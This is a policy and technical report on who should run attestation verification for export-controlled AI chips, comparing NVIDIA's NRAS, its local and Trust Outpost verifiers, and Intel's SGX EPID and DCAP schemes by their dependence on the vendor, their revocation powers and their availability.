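# Who should run attestation verification services for governed AI chips

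## What an attestation verifier does and which powers it holds

AI chips are the processors that data centres use, often by the thousand, to train and run AI models. Many current chips carry a secret key in the silicon, which they can use to sign a statement, called an attestation, about their identity, their settings and the firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the chip) they are running. An attestation doesn't prove anything until someone has checked it against records of which keys belong to genuine chips and which firmware is sound. The verifier is the party that does this check and issues a verdict.

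Chipmakers already run verifiers for commercial customers, who mostly want to know that a rented machine is genuine before they send it confidential data. Governments that restrict the sale of AI chips have begun to consider using the same technique for the harder task of finding out what happens to chips after they are sold. The chipmaker, a government agency or a neutral third party could run the verifier for this purpose, and any of them would have considerable power over other people's hardware.

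### Governed chips

A governed chip is an AI chip whose location, owner or use is subject to a legal or contractual condition that someone must check. The main examples are chips subject to export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces these controls, restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that the controls depend on someone being able to confirm after the sale who uses a chip and for what, detect its diversion through a third country, and stop barred buyers from renting equivalent computing power from a cloud company. The controls provide no means of doing any of this, and Ansari concludes that mechanisms in the hardware are therefore necessary. This slightly overstates the case, since inspectors can also visit a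 data centre and read the serial numbers, but visits are occasional and a chip can be moved the day after one.

Cloud providers have their own reasons to use attestation. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security hardware, gives two: counterfeit parts enter the supply chain, and after a security bug the operator has to confirm that the fix has reached every machine. Customers also now expect continuous remote proof that the machines running their work are genuine. A provider that bought its chips under an export licence may have to prove to the regulator that it still has them.

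### How a verifier checks one chip

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys an AI chip under a US export licence that names the company and the data centre where the chip will be installed. Some months later, BIS wants to know whether the chip is genuine and running unaltered firmware.

The standard vocabulary used here comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. *RFC 9334*, an informational IETF document on remote attestation architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work into roles. The attester, here the Malaysian chip, produces the evidence. The verifier appraises that evidence. The relying party, here BIS, acts on the verdict, but a cloud provider or a customer could also fill this role. One organisation may hold several roles at once.

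Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, set out the procedure for a GPU (graphics processing unit, the commonest kind of AI chip) of NVIDIA's Hopper generation. For the Malaysian chip it would run like this:

1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted. Without it, someone could record one honest report and replay it for years.
2. The chip writes a report that contains the nonce and its measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. It signs the report with an attestation key that it generates at start-up. A permanent identity key inside the device signs the public half of that attestation key, which ties the report to this particular chip.
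3. The verifier follows the certificate chain, a series of signed records that leads from the chip's keys up to the chipmaker. The device certificate in that chain is the chipmaker's signed record that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The verifier also asks an online certificate status service whether the chipmaker has revoked any certificate in the chain, that is, declared it no longer valid. The usual protocol for this question is OCSP, the Online Certificate Status Protocol.
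4. With the chip's key established, the verifier checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, fetches the reference values for those versions (the published list of measurements that count as correct) and compares the measurements one by one.

If everything matches, the verifier signs a verdict and the chip passes. Birkholz and colleagues point out that this is convenient for the relying party, which needs a trust relationship only with the verifier instead of with every manufacturer. This arrangement also gives the verifier its power, because a relying party that sees only the verdict cannot tell whether it is correct.

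NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in a verdict, which include the chip's model, unique identifier, firmware versions, debug state and certificate status. None of these fields records the user or location, so a pass doesn't prove who is using the chip or, by itself, where the chip is.

### Five jobs behind one verdict

Running the verifier involves five jobs, which different organisations can hold. The verdict on the Malaysian chip depends on all five.

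| Job | Role in the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing device certificates | Endorser | The chipmaker |
| Publishing reference values | Reference value provider | The chipmaker |
| Publishing revocations | No separate role | Whoever issued the certificate |
| Setting the appraisal policy, the rules that turn evidence into a pass or a fail | Verifier owner | The verifier's administrator |
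| Acting on the verdict | Relying party | A regulator, cloud provider or customer |

Whoever issues device certificates decides which keys count as belonging to genuine chips. A dishonest employee of the chipmaker, or a thief with its signing key, could certify a key held in an ordinary server in Malaysia. The server could then answer BIS's challenges as if it were the chip, producing a false pass while the chip itself works in another country. The issuer could also cause a false fail by letting a legitimate chip's certificate expire. Birkholz and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which the verifier stores the keys of individual devices and trusts only those, rather than every key the manufacturer vouches for. A certificate forged after the sale would then be useless. But someone must first establish that each stored key sits in a genuine chip, either by asking the manufacturer or by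 analyzing the device's security, so the verifier usually still depends on the chipmaker.

The publisher of reference values decides which firmware is correct. If it adds the fingerprint of a doctored version to the list, the Malaysian chip can run that version and pass. If it leaves a legitimate version off, the chip fails although nothing is wrong with it. Genuine chips can also fail by accident. Hopper GPUs have a repair mechanism that permanently switches off faulty memory channels, and the repair changes the measurements that the chip reports. Drivers older than version r550.127.05 did not recognise the change as legitimate, so genuine GPUs failed attestation with a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA had to issue an advisory explaining that these failures were not a security vulnerability, and a regulator who mistook them for tampering would have accused honest owners.

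Revocation is the bluntest of the five powers. The publisher of revocations could revoke the Malaysian chip's certificate over an unpaid bill or a diplomatic quarrel, and a sound chip would fail verification. Revoking a certificate further up the chain would fail every chip that depends on it. The publisher could also cause a false pass by doing nothing, for instance if it learned that a chip's key had been stolen and did not revoke the certificate. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user of a GPU with a revoked certificate stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. A revocation may be permanent or only a temporary hold, according to documentation from Nexus, a supplier of certificate software, and NVIDIA's verdict format includes a warning for certificates on hold.

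The appraisal policy is less visible and gives its owner more discretion. A policy that accepts any genuine chip with correct firmware would also accept a smuggled chip of the same model. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, and so cannot admit every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. BIS would therefore need a policy that checks chips against a list of licensed chips' identifiers, and whoever maintained that list could add a smuggled chip or remove the Malaysian one. Even a small rule, such as requiring firmware released yesterday, would fail every owner who has not yet installed it.

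An omitted rule can go unnoticed for a long time. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, tested an open-source verifier with evidence from a simulated TPM, a security chip found in ordinary computers. The verifier checked the signature and the measurements but never compared the nonce in the evidence with the one it had sent, so an old report still passed. It also repeated the current nonce in its answer, which hid the omission. Sokolov read the source code and found the same gap in a second TPM scheme, but the three schemes he audited for other platforms did compare the nonce. After a one-line code change and one additional policy rule, the replayed report failed. These findings don't concern GPUs directly, but a GPU verifier with the same gap would let a smuggler record the Malaysian chip's report, sabotage its firmware and go on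 presenting the recording.

A verifier's verdict affects security only if the relying party acts on it. Trusted Computing Group notes that a verifier has no effect on security if its results go into a log that nobody reads. If BIS or the cloud company ignores a fail, the result is the same as if the Malaysian chip had passed. A relying party can also overreact by scrapping the chip over a temporary fault, and the group warns that one bad signal can lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly condemned. Even a correct verdict can be misread, as it would be if BIS took a pass as proof that the chip was still in Malaysia.

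Someone must also operate the verifier. The operator holds the key that signs verdicts and could sign a false one even if the inputs were accurate. One safeguard that Birkholz and colleagues propose is for the relying party to demand an attestation from the verifier before accepting its results. A simpler safeguard is for the relying party to repeat the check itself, if it can get the chip's report and the reference values.

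An attestation system's design determines how far these jobs can be divided among different parties. *TrustMee* (2026) presents a system in which the hardware vendor writes and signs the code that reads its own devices' evidence. The verifier's operator runs that code in isolation, applies the policy and signs the verdict, and the relying party makes the final decision. NVIDIA does more of these jobs itself. Its services publish the reference values and answer revocation queries for its chips, and, according to its *Architecture Overview*, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) also issues a signed verdict.

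### Four tests for a verifier

Four tests make it possible to compare a chipmaker, an agency and a third party in the same role.

Single-vendor dependence is a matter of how many of the five jobs only one company can do, and whether anyone could take over a job if that company refused, failed or lost control of its keys. Who runs the verifier is a poor guide to this. If BIS ran its own verifier but had to fetch reference values and revocations from the chipmaker for every check, the chipmaker could still cause a false pass or a false fail.

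Foreign-government trust concerns states that have no authority over the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. Malaysian officials might find an American verifier technically sound and still decline to rely on it, because the US government could order a policy change or a revocation. They might also object to sending it evidence, which reveals much about a device and possibly about its users. An attacker who learns from it that a machine runs weak firmware can target that machine. The test is whether a foreign government can repeat the check with its own staff, limit what leaves the country and contest a decision.

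Availability matters because a relying party that cannot reach the verifier must either accept the chip, which is called failing open, or refuse it, which is called failing closed. Birkholz and colleagues make refusal the default, since their relying party does not treat a device as compliant until it has an authentic verdict. Intel applies the same principle in its own verifier, which forwards GPU evidence to NRAS and returns an error instead of a verdict if NRAS is unavailable. If the rule for governed chips is to fail open, a smuggler can avoid verification by disconnecting the chip from the network, without forging any evidence. If the rule is to fail closed, an outage at the verifier puts lawful owners in breach. A long outage could also idle the hardware if the chip needs an operating licence, a signed and expiring permission without which it would stop or slow down.

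Stored answers ease the dilemma. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device obtains a verdict in advance and can show it to several relying parties. In their background-check model, the relying party forwards the evidence to the verifier, so the verifier has to be working at that moment. Certificate status answers can also be stored, and the software described in NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* can keep one for a set number of seconds. However, storing answers can delay the effect of revocation. An answer valid for 24 hours can carry the Malaysian chip through an outage of up to a day, but it can also let a revoked chip pass for up to a day.

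The power to revoke covers who can make a chip fail, on what grounds, whether for one chip or a whole class, and whether the owner can appeal. How widely a revocation applies depends heavily on the instrument used. If an agency that runs a verifier blacklists the Malaysian chip in its own appraisal policy, the chip fails only for the relying parties that use that verifier. If the chipmaker revokes the device certificate, the chip fails at every verifier that consults the chipmaker's status service and treats a revoked certificate as a fail.

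## NVIDIA's attestation service: how a GPU is checked and what depends on NVIDIA

NVIDIA designs many of the AI chips that US export controls cover, and it already runs a verifier for them, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Two other online services support NRAS. The RIM service publishes reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), and the certificate status service answers OCSP queries. The status service opened to general use in July 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*, and at first covered only the H100 GPU and its driver and firmware files.

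NVIDIA built these services for customers who rent a machine and want to know that it is genuine. But in a smuggling case, everyone with access to the machine may want the check to give a false result, so a regulator cannot simply adopt NVIDIA's advice to its customers.

### From the fused key to the signed token

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed the check on an H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation software. They could extract the certificates and the signed report, but they had to infer much of what happens inside the GPU from NVIDIA's patents and talks because its firmware is closed.

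The check depends on the Device Identity Key, a secret that NVIDIA burns into fuses in the chip during manufacture. Each GPU has a different key, which nobody can change afterwards. Gu and colleagues found evidence that only one of the processors inside the GPU can read it. According to an NVIDIA talk, a different internal processor handles attestation, and outsiders cannot determine which account is right. At start-up, the GPU combines the Device Identity Key with measurements of its firmware to produce the attestation key, which signs reports. Altered firmware should therefore produce a different attestation key. The verifier also checks that a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.

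Gu and colleagues leave some physical attacks out of their analysis, such as opening the chip's package and probing its wiring, which they consider difficult and likely to ruin the chip. But a smuggler can keep a chip for years and may be able to sacrifice several. A key recovered from one GPU would let an ordinary server impersonate that GPU, though not any other.

The verifier first collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU, one for the attestation key and one for the Device Identity Key. The other three, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate, come from NVIDIA's driver. Since the driver runs on the machine being checked, someone could tamper with it and supply a false root. The verifier therefore discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy. It then checks the signatures that link the chip's certificates to that root.

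The verifier also queries NVIDIA's certificate status service about the certificates in the chain, and the service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each. By default, the verifier includes a fresh nonce in each query and checks that the response contains it, so that nobody can reuse an old "good" response after a certificate is revoked. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* specifies that a query must identify the certificate, so NVIDIA can see which chip someone is checking even when NVIDIA doesn't run the verifier.

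If the certificates are valid, the verifier requests the attestation report. An H100's report contains 64 records, each with the fingerprint of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. After checking the report's signature, the verifier uses these version numbers to fetch one manifest for the driver and one for the VBIOS from the RIM service. An IETF wiki page describes the RIM service as public and shows how to request a list of its manifests. The list also covers network cards and the switches that connect GPUs.

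The verifier checks each manifest's own certificate chain much as it checks the chip's, again asking NVIDIA whether the certificates are still valid. It then compares each measurement in the report with the permitted values. A mismatch may be a sign of tampering, but NVIDIA also lists a developer mode and unsupported software versions as possible causes.

If NRAS has done this work, it returns its verdict as a signed token in a standard format, the Entity Attestation Token. The token has an overall result and a digest of the detailed claims about the GPU, so the recipient can detect any later change to the details. These are the main fields in version 3.0 of the format, as NVIDIA defines them:

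| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | Whether the check as a whole succeeded |
| `eat_nonce` | The nonce for this check |
| `ueid`, `hwmodel` | The chip's unique identifier and its model |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version`, `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | The driver and VBIOS versions |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the reference values |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | The expiry date and status of the chip's certificates and, after a revocation, the reason |
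| `secboot`, `dbgstat` | Whether secure boot and debugging are on |
| `x-nvidia-attestation-warning` | Whether a certificate is on hold |

For an export regulator, the identifier is probably the most useful of these fields. BIS could compare it with its own list of licensed chips without NVIDIA changing anything. BIS would also have to choose the nonce itself. Otherwise, the Malaysian cloud company could present a token it had obtained months earlier.

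NVIDIA describes its verifier as a tool for GPUs in confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. An owner who does not need that mode may never switch it on, so a regulator relying on the verifier would have to require it. Even then, the owner could switch the mode on for the check and off again afterwards, resetting the GPU each time for the change to take effect. The token would describe the chip only as it was during the check. NVIDIA has a separate product, Fleet Intelligence, for regularly monitoring many GPUs.

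A failed check does not disable the chip. In the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier reports its result and the user chooses whether to put the GPU into its ready state. This works when the user would want to stop after a failed check, as a bank renting a GPU would. If the user is a smuggler, someone outside the machine has to act on the result.

### What leaves NVIDIA when the customer runs the verifier

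NVIDIA's *Integration Options* lists three arrangements, called remote, local and Trust Outpost. In the remote arrangement, software on the customer's machine collects the evidence and sends it to NRAS, which does everything else. In the local arrangement, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the customer's software collects the evidence and makes the comparison, but it still calls NVIDIA's RIM and certificate status services. Trust Outpost is a verifier for large customers. It runs on their premises and keeps copies of the manifests and status answers. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* explains that customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

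The three arrangements divide the five jobs, and the running of the verifier, as follows:

| Job | Remote (NRAS) | Local (hybrid) | Trust Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing device certificates | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Publishing reference values | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, with copies on site |
| Publishing revocations | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, with copies on site |
| Setting the appraisal policy | NVIDIA; the relying party can add rules | The verifier's operator | The customer |
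| Acting on the verdict | The relying party | The relying party | The relying party |
| Running the verifier | NVIDIA | The verifier's operator | The customer |

The customer's choice of arrangement changes only who sets the appraisal policy and who runs the verifier. Acting on the verdict was never NVIDIA's job, and NVIDIA does the other three jobs under every arrangement.

Issuing device certificates is the hardest function to move away from NVIDIA. NVIDIA puts the key into the silicon and signs the certificate showing that the key is genuine, so another issuer would need either NVIDIA's help at the factory or some other proof of which chip holds each key. Some NVIDIA products also have a separate security chip, called the external root of trust. NVIDIA supplies that chip's certificates and explicitly does not support certificates from other issuers.

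Reference values are slightly more flexible. NVIDIA's *RIM Store* describes a setting, still listed in NVIDIA's current guide, that lets a verifier read manifests from its own disk. BIS could download the manifests, delete those for firmware it considered unsafe and run its verifier with the rest. It couldn't add its own manifests, because the verifier accepts only those with a valid NVIDIA signature. If BIS wrote its own verifier, it could instead use measurements recorded from a GPU it trusted. A match would then prove that another chip had the same firmware, but BIS would still be relying on NVIDIA's assurance that the firmware was sound.

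An outsider, even a foreign government with capable engineers, would find that difficult to test. With confidential computing mode on, Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million addresses in the H100's control registers, the locations through which a computer configures the chip. The protection hid all but 1,042 of them. NVIDIA publishes no description of what each register does, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the exposed ones mattered, and they called on the company to explain them.

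The customer can copy NVIDIA's responses to revocation checks and point the software at a different address to fetch them. The customer cannot create new responses, because the verifier checks that each one is signed by a responder it trusts. NVIDIA has published the source code of its attestation tools, so an agency that ran the verifier could alter it to ignore a revocation by NVIDIA, but other relying parties would not have to accept the result.

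Software from other organisations often depends on the same NVIDIA services. Trustee, an open-source verifier that releases secrets to machines that pass a check, sends GPU evidence to NRAS by default when users set it up as NVIDIA's *Attestation* recommends. Intel Trust Authority, a commercial verifier from a rival chipmaker, can check GPU evidence locally but still relies on NVIDIA for the manifests and certificate status.

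NVIDIA may also control who can use the services. In 2025 it announced that users of all three would need an access key tied to an NVIDIA account from 15 August. It is unclear how strictly it enforces this. NVIDIA's own example of a status query includes no key, and neither does the RIM query on the IETF wiki. If NVIDIA enforces the rule, it could shut out an agency or auditor by closing their account, without revoking any certificates.

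### Is NRAS the most secure option?

NVIDIA makes this claim in the title of its page *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Its comparison of the three arrangements also rates the security of NRAS as "highest" and that of the other two as "high", but doesn't explain the difference.

NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Verification* gives the best reason for the rating. If the verifier runs on the machine under test, anyone with administrator rights may be able to alter the verifier to report a pass. NVIDIA therefore recommends local verification only in a trusted execution environment (a protected area of the processor that the machine's operator cannot read or change) or in a remote attestation service in a secure cloud. NRAS avoids the problem because NVIDIA runs it remotely, in a protected environment that, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, can itself prove what it is running.

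NRAS is clearly safer than a verifier on the Malaysian company's own server, but BIS would have no reason to put its verifier there. If BIS ran NVIDIA's local verifier in its own secure data centre, it would be following NVIDIA's second recommendation, and the cloud company's administrators couldn't access it. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the local verifier discourages standalone use in production, but it recommends running the same check through NVIDIA's wider software toolkit, so this isn't an objection to local verification itself.

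A trusted execution environment on the company's machine would suit a regulator less well. It keeps the machine's operator out, but the tenant decides what software runs inside it. That works when the tenant is a bank protecting its own data, but if the tenant were helping to hide a diversion, BIS would have to verify the software in the environment as well as the GPU.

NRAS also gives no protection against a failure at NVIDIA, and relying on it adds another point of failure. Someone who stole the key that signs NRAS tokens could issue passes for chips that were never checked, and a court or government might order NVIDIA to do the same. An agency that ran its own verifier could ignore NRAS tokens and would be safe from forged ones. Like every NRAS user, though, it would still be exposed if someone stole the keys that sign NVIDIA's device certificates.

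The protected environment should reduce this risk if outsiders can inspect it. One NRAS error code refers to a failure to download a "Nitro" attestation document, which suggests that the service runs in an Amazon Nitro enclave. A relying party with this document and a trusted fingerprint of the NRAS software could check which program had signed its token. NVIDIA's introduction to NRAS doesn't explain how to do this.

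NRAS is less confidential than a local verifier. NVIDIA collects users' IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, and says that it deletes them once it no longer needs them to provide and protect the service. If a Malaysian ministry checked every GPU in the country through NRAS, it would give an American company a fairly good inventory of them. Running the verifier itself would keep the full reports in the country, although the status queries would still reveal individual chips unless the ministry used stored answers.

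NVIDIA's label is reasonable advice for a customer who has no safe place to run a verifier, but it doesn't show that a regulator would get more reliable results from NRAS than from its own well-run verifier.

### Revoked certificates and certificates on hold

If NVIDIA revokes a certificate in a chip's certificate chain, the chip fails the check and its owner can't fix it, so NVIDIA advises replacement. If NVIDIA revokes the certificate behind a driver or VBIOS manifest, every GPU with that version fails, but owners can recover by switching to a version that is still valid. NVIDIA can therefore use revocation to force an update after a security bug, but it could also do so for reasons customers would dislike.

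Expiry can have the same effect as revocation. NVIDIA tells users whose device has an expired certificate to find a replacement. The Malaysian company might then have to apply for another export licence even though its chip still works.

The way NRAS reports a revocation could also confuse a regulator. NVIDIA's documentation lists error codes that NRAS returns with an empty set of claims, including 5002 when a certificate has been revoked and 5001 when NRAS could not query the status service. BIS would have to treat these differently. If its software accepted a chip whenever NRAS returned an error, to avoid penalizing lawful owners during an outage, it would also accept revoked chips.

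According to NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*, a hold (the temporary form of revocation) on a manifest's certificate means that the driver or firmware is early-access software, which customers can try before its full release. The default policy accepts only the status "good", so a GPU with such software fails unless whoever configures the verifier chooses to allow holds. A regulator who saw the hold warning in a token should not take it as a sign of suspicion.

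The meaning of a hold on a chip's own certificate is less clear, because NVIDIA explains the hold only for manifests. An older setting in its Python software also covers only manifest certificates and is off by default, according to a copy of NVIDIA's instructions in the package directory of Socket, a software security company. An agency that ran its own verifier could write a rule for chips on hold. A relying party that received only the overall result from someone else's verifier could not apply its own rule, because it would not know which rule had produced the result.

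NVIDIA's guides to its verifier and status service do not list the grounds on which the company may revoke a chip's certificate, and they describe no appeal. Certificate issuers usually state such grounds in a certificate policy. NVIDIA may still have such rules, because the website for its device identity services has headings for certificate policies and for reporting issues. For failed checks, the guides direct users to an email address and to the attestation software's public issue tracker. These technical support channels give a cloud company no deadline for an answer and no independent review of the decision.

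A newer token would at least help the company find out what had happened. Version 2.0 of the format uses one true-or-false field for the whole state of the chip's certificate chain, so a revoked certificate looks the same as an expired one. Version 3.0 separates these cases and gives a reason for a revocation, normally as a short standard code. The code might indicate that a key was compromised, but it would not include the evidence.

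The certificate chain that Gu and colleagues found also includes a "Model Certificate" between the individual chip and NVIDIA's root. If this certificate covers a whole model, as the name suggests, NVIDIA could make every GPU of that model fail attestation at once by revoking it. NVIDIA would have strong commercial reasons not to do this to paying customers, but an order from the US government might override them.

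### When a service is down

If the attestation software cannot reach a service, it retries. NVIDIA says that if the failure continues, the software abandons the check and returns an error. The verifier therefore fails closed, but the relying party still decides whether to accept a chip without a verdict.

NVIDIA has a public status page where users can see whether NRAS, the RIM service and the certificate status service are working. Its guides promise no level of availability and describe no past outage, so the effect of relying on several services can only be illustrated with assumed figures. Suppose that a check needs all three, that each works 99.9% of the time and that they fail independently. The chance that all three work at a given moment is

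0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997, or 99.7%.

A check would be impossible for about 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours if it depended on only one service. The local arrangement depends on two, the RIM service and the status service, so checks would be impossible for about 17.5 hours a year. If the operator also kept the manifests on its own disk, it would need only the status service, and the total would fall to about 9 hours, not counting failures of the operator's own equipment.

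The assumption that the three services fail independently is doubtful, because they belong to one company and may share a network, a cloud provider or a login system. If they always failed together, total downtime would be 9 hours instead of 26, but each failure would stop every kind of check at once.

Whether 26 hours matters depends on the regulator's rule. If the Malaysian company had to pass a check every time it restarted a machine, the outages could leave expensive hardware idle. If it had to pass once in any seven days, only an outage of about a week would put it in breach. A regulator can remove most of the risk from short outages by allowing time to retry, but with a seven-day window, a diverted chip could go unnoticed for up to a week.

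A deliberate change by NVIDIA could have stopped checks just as an outage would. On 5 August 2025, the company changed how software presents its access key to the status service. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the change is incompatible with earlier versions, and this feature requires version 2.6.2 or later of its attestation tools. Queries from customers who used a key and had not updated would have failed, even though the service was running normally. Regulators who rely on a company's service would need advance notice of such changes, and probably a period in which both the old and new versions work.

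Stored status answers help with short outages, but NVIDIA's software never keeps one past its "next update" time, which NVIDIA sets. Reusing an answer also means turning off the nonce in the status query, because an old answer can't contain a new nonce. NVIDIA warns that someone could then replay an outdated answer, and recommends an encrypted connection to the status service as a partial remedy. This replay risk matters most when the verifier is on the owner's premises, since the owner of a revoked chip may control the network and could supply a "good" answer from the day before.

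NVIDIA's descriptions of air-gapped use (on a network with no outside connection) are inconsistent. NVIDIA recommends the local verifier for air-gapped sites and promises no dependence on the network after the initial setup. But the comparison table on the same page lists the verifier's network dependence as "medium", and by default the verifier calls two of NVIDIA's online services. On an isolated network those calls would fail and the check would end in an error. Storing manifests on the local disk would remove the need for one of the services, but the verifier would still need certificate status answers.

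Trust Outpost fits this case better because it stores both. NVIDIA rates its network dependence as "none", but the stored data still has to come from NVIDIA and eventually goes out of date. When the certificates on old manifests expire, NVIDIA advises installing newer software. If Trust Outpost limits how long status answers remain valid, as the rest of NVIDIA's software does, someone has to bring in new answers before the old ones expire. A ministry with Trust Outpost in its own building could then keep checking chips through an outage at NVIDIA. But if NVIDIA stopped supplying answers altogether, the ministry would soon have to either accept expired ones or fail every chip.

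## Intel: from a compulsory vendor service to verification that others can run

Intel once had more control over verification than NVIDIA has now. It ran the only service that could check evidence from its SGX processors, and it decided which developers' software could use the processors' protection. From 2018 it let customers take over both tasks, and in 2025 it closed the original service.

Intel introduced SGX (Software Guard Extensions) in 2015 for ordinary computer processors rather than AI chips. It lets a program run in an enclave, Intel's version of a trusted execution environment. The signed evidence, which Intel calls a quote, identifies the program in the enclave and the processor's patch level (which security updates it has). A hospital could use a quote to confirm that a rented server had a genuine Intel processor and the right program before sending it patient records.

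### Why every check went through Intel

Intel designed its first scheme for personal computers, whose owners might not want every online service to recognise their machine. *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (Knauth, Steiner and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Intel's research laboratory, explains the signature method, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which puts processors into groups. Each processor has its own private key, but one public key checks signatures from the whole group. A valid signature proves that a genuine processor in the group signed the quote, without revealing which one.

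Anyone with an EPID group's public key can check a signature, so EPID doesn't require a central verifier. Intel chose not to publish those keys and set up the Intel Attestation Service instead. *MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) points out that the processor also encrypted the signed quote, so whoever received it had to forward it to Intel. According to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), the company had noticed while designing SGX that few services let people use TPMs, the older security chips, for general attestation. It apparently wanted SGX to have a working verifier from the start.

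A relying party had to register with Intel before it could submit a quote, with an optional nonce, and receive a signed report. According to Intel, the service checked only the platform, so the relying party still had to compare the program's measurement with the value it expected. The signed report included a copy of the quote's contents, so other parties could confirm that Intel had issued the verdict, but they couldn't repeat the check.

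Intel's verdicts left some decisions to the relying party. Intel told relying parties not to trust a quote if it had revoked the key, but they could decide whether to accept one from a processor that merely lacked an update or had a risky setting. Since EPID hid the identity of each processor, Intel couldn't revoke an individual chip's certificate. Instead, it kept three revocation lists, which covered whole groups, known private keys, and signatures from compromised keys that Intel did not have.

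This anonymity would not have suited an export regulator. BIS needs to know that the chip in Malaysia is the one on the licence, and an EPID signature proves only that the chip belongs to a group. Intel also offered a linkable mode, which let a relying party tell when two quotes came from the same processor. BIS could have recorded a processor's pseudonym at installation and recognised it later. Intel preferred this mode as protection against compromise, presumably because a stolen key used on a hundred machines would otherwise look like a hundred genuine processors.

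The service was also a single point of failure, because nobody else could check a new quote during an outage. Intel aimed for 99.9% availability in production use but did not guarantee it.

### Intel's approval before software could launch

Intel also decided who could write production software for enclaves. Under the procedure Intel described in 2018, a developer signed a licence agreement, signed an empty test enclave with its own key, and sent Intel a registration form with the enclave's signature file. If Intel approved the application, it added the developer's signing key to a list. Whenever a machine loaded an enclave, it checked this list and aborted the load if the signer was missing.

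The licence was free, but Intel's *Unable to Determine Fees for a Production License* describes it as subject to approval. Intel expected applicants to demonstrate secure programming, promise not to write malware and keep their signing keys in tamper-proof hardware, with physical protection such as cameras and guards. They also had to describe their software in detail and answer follow-up questions. Intel reasoned that a developer who can launch an enclave is in a position of trust on someone else's machine. The concern is reasonable, but the arrangement gave one American company a veto over production enclaves in every country, so even a Malaysian ministry writing its own would have had to describe it to Intel first.

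The approval list was less vulnerable to outages than the attestation service. A machine tried to download the current list each time it restarted. If the download failed, it used the copy supplied with the application, so approved software could keep running while Intel's servers were down. But a machine without a network connection might have continued to accept a developer whom Intel had since removed.

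In December 2018, Intel announced Flexible Launch Control, a processor feature that lets the platform's owner decide which enclaves can launch. Intel's *Register Your Production Enclave* therefore lists Intel and the organisation that manages the hardware as the two possible launch approvers. Users of older processors, which lacked the feature, still needed the licence and a place on Intel's list, as Scott explained on Intel's support forum.

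Giving owners this control need not weaken verification, because the quote identifies the program in the enclave no matter who approved it. BIS could let the Malaysian company launch any program but accept quotes only from the one BIS expected.

### Intel's certificates and other people's verifiers

Large companies had told Intel that they wanted to run their own attestation. Intel's *Orientation Guide*, published in 2019, lists four limitations of relying on Intel's service:

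- Some networks cannot reach the internet while they are operating.
- Some organisations don't want to outsource decisions about trust.
- Peer-to-peer applications work better without a single point of verification.
- Some operators have requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy.

All but the peer-to-peer case could apply to a regulator.

Intel's answer was a set of software and services called Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). It replaces the group signature with an ordinary one. Each processor derives a key from a secret inside it, and Intel issues a certificate for that key. A check then works as follows:

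1. When the operator installs a server, it runs a tool that collects the processor's identifying information and requests the processor's certificate from Intel.
2. The operator downloads Intel's revocation lists, its patch-level data and the identity of the quoting enclave, the program that signs quotes. Intel signs all this material.
3. The operator stores everything in a cache on its own network. Only a proxy server needs access to the internet.
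4. When a relying party asks for proof, the server produces a quote. The verifier checks the signatures up to Intel's root certificate, searches the revocation lists and compares the processor's patch level with Intel's data.
5. The verifier or the relying party compares the program's measurement with the value it expects.

Intel takes no active part in the last two steps. Knauth and colleagues add that a processor's certificate lasts for years, so an operator can use one copy for many checks. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, documentation for a software product that uses SGX, notes that this makes an application less dependent on outside services and a live internet connection.

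DCAP also reveals less to the chipmaker during a check than NVIDIA's certificate status service does. That service receives a query about a particular chip, while a DCAP verifier downloads the whole revocation list and searches it locally, so Intel doesn't learn which processor someone is checking. Intel does learn about each processor earlier, when the operator requests its certificate.

The change affected the five jobs, and two related tasks, as follows:

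| Job | Old service (EPID) | DCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing device certificates | Intel, through group keys | Intel, with a certificate for each processor |
| Publishing reference values | Intel for the platform; the relying party for its own program | The same, with copies of Intel's data on site |
| Publishing revocations | Intel | Intel, with copies on site |
| Setting the appraisal policy | Intel; the relying party for unpatched or misconfigured machines | The verifier's operator |
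| Acting on the verdict | The relying party | The relying party |
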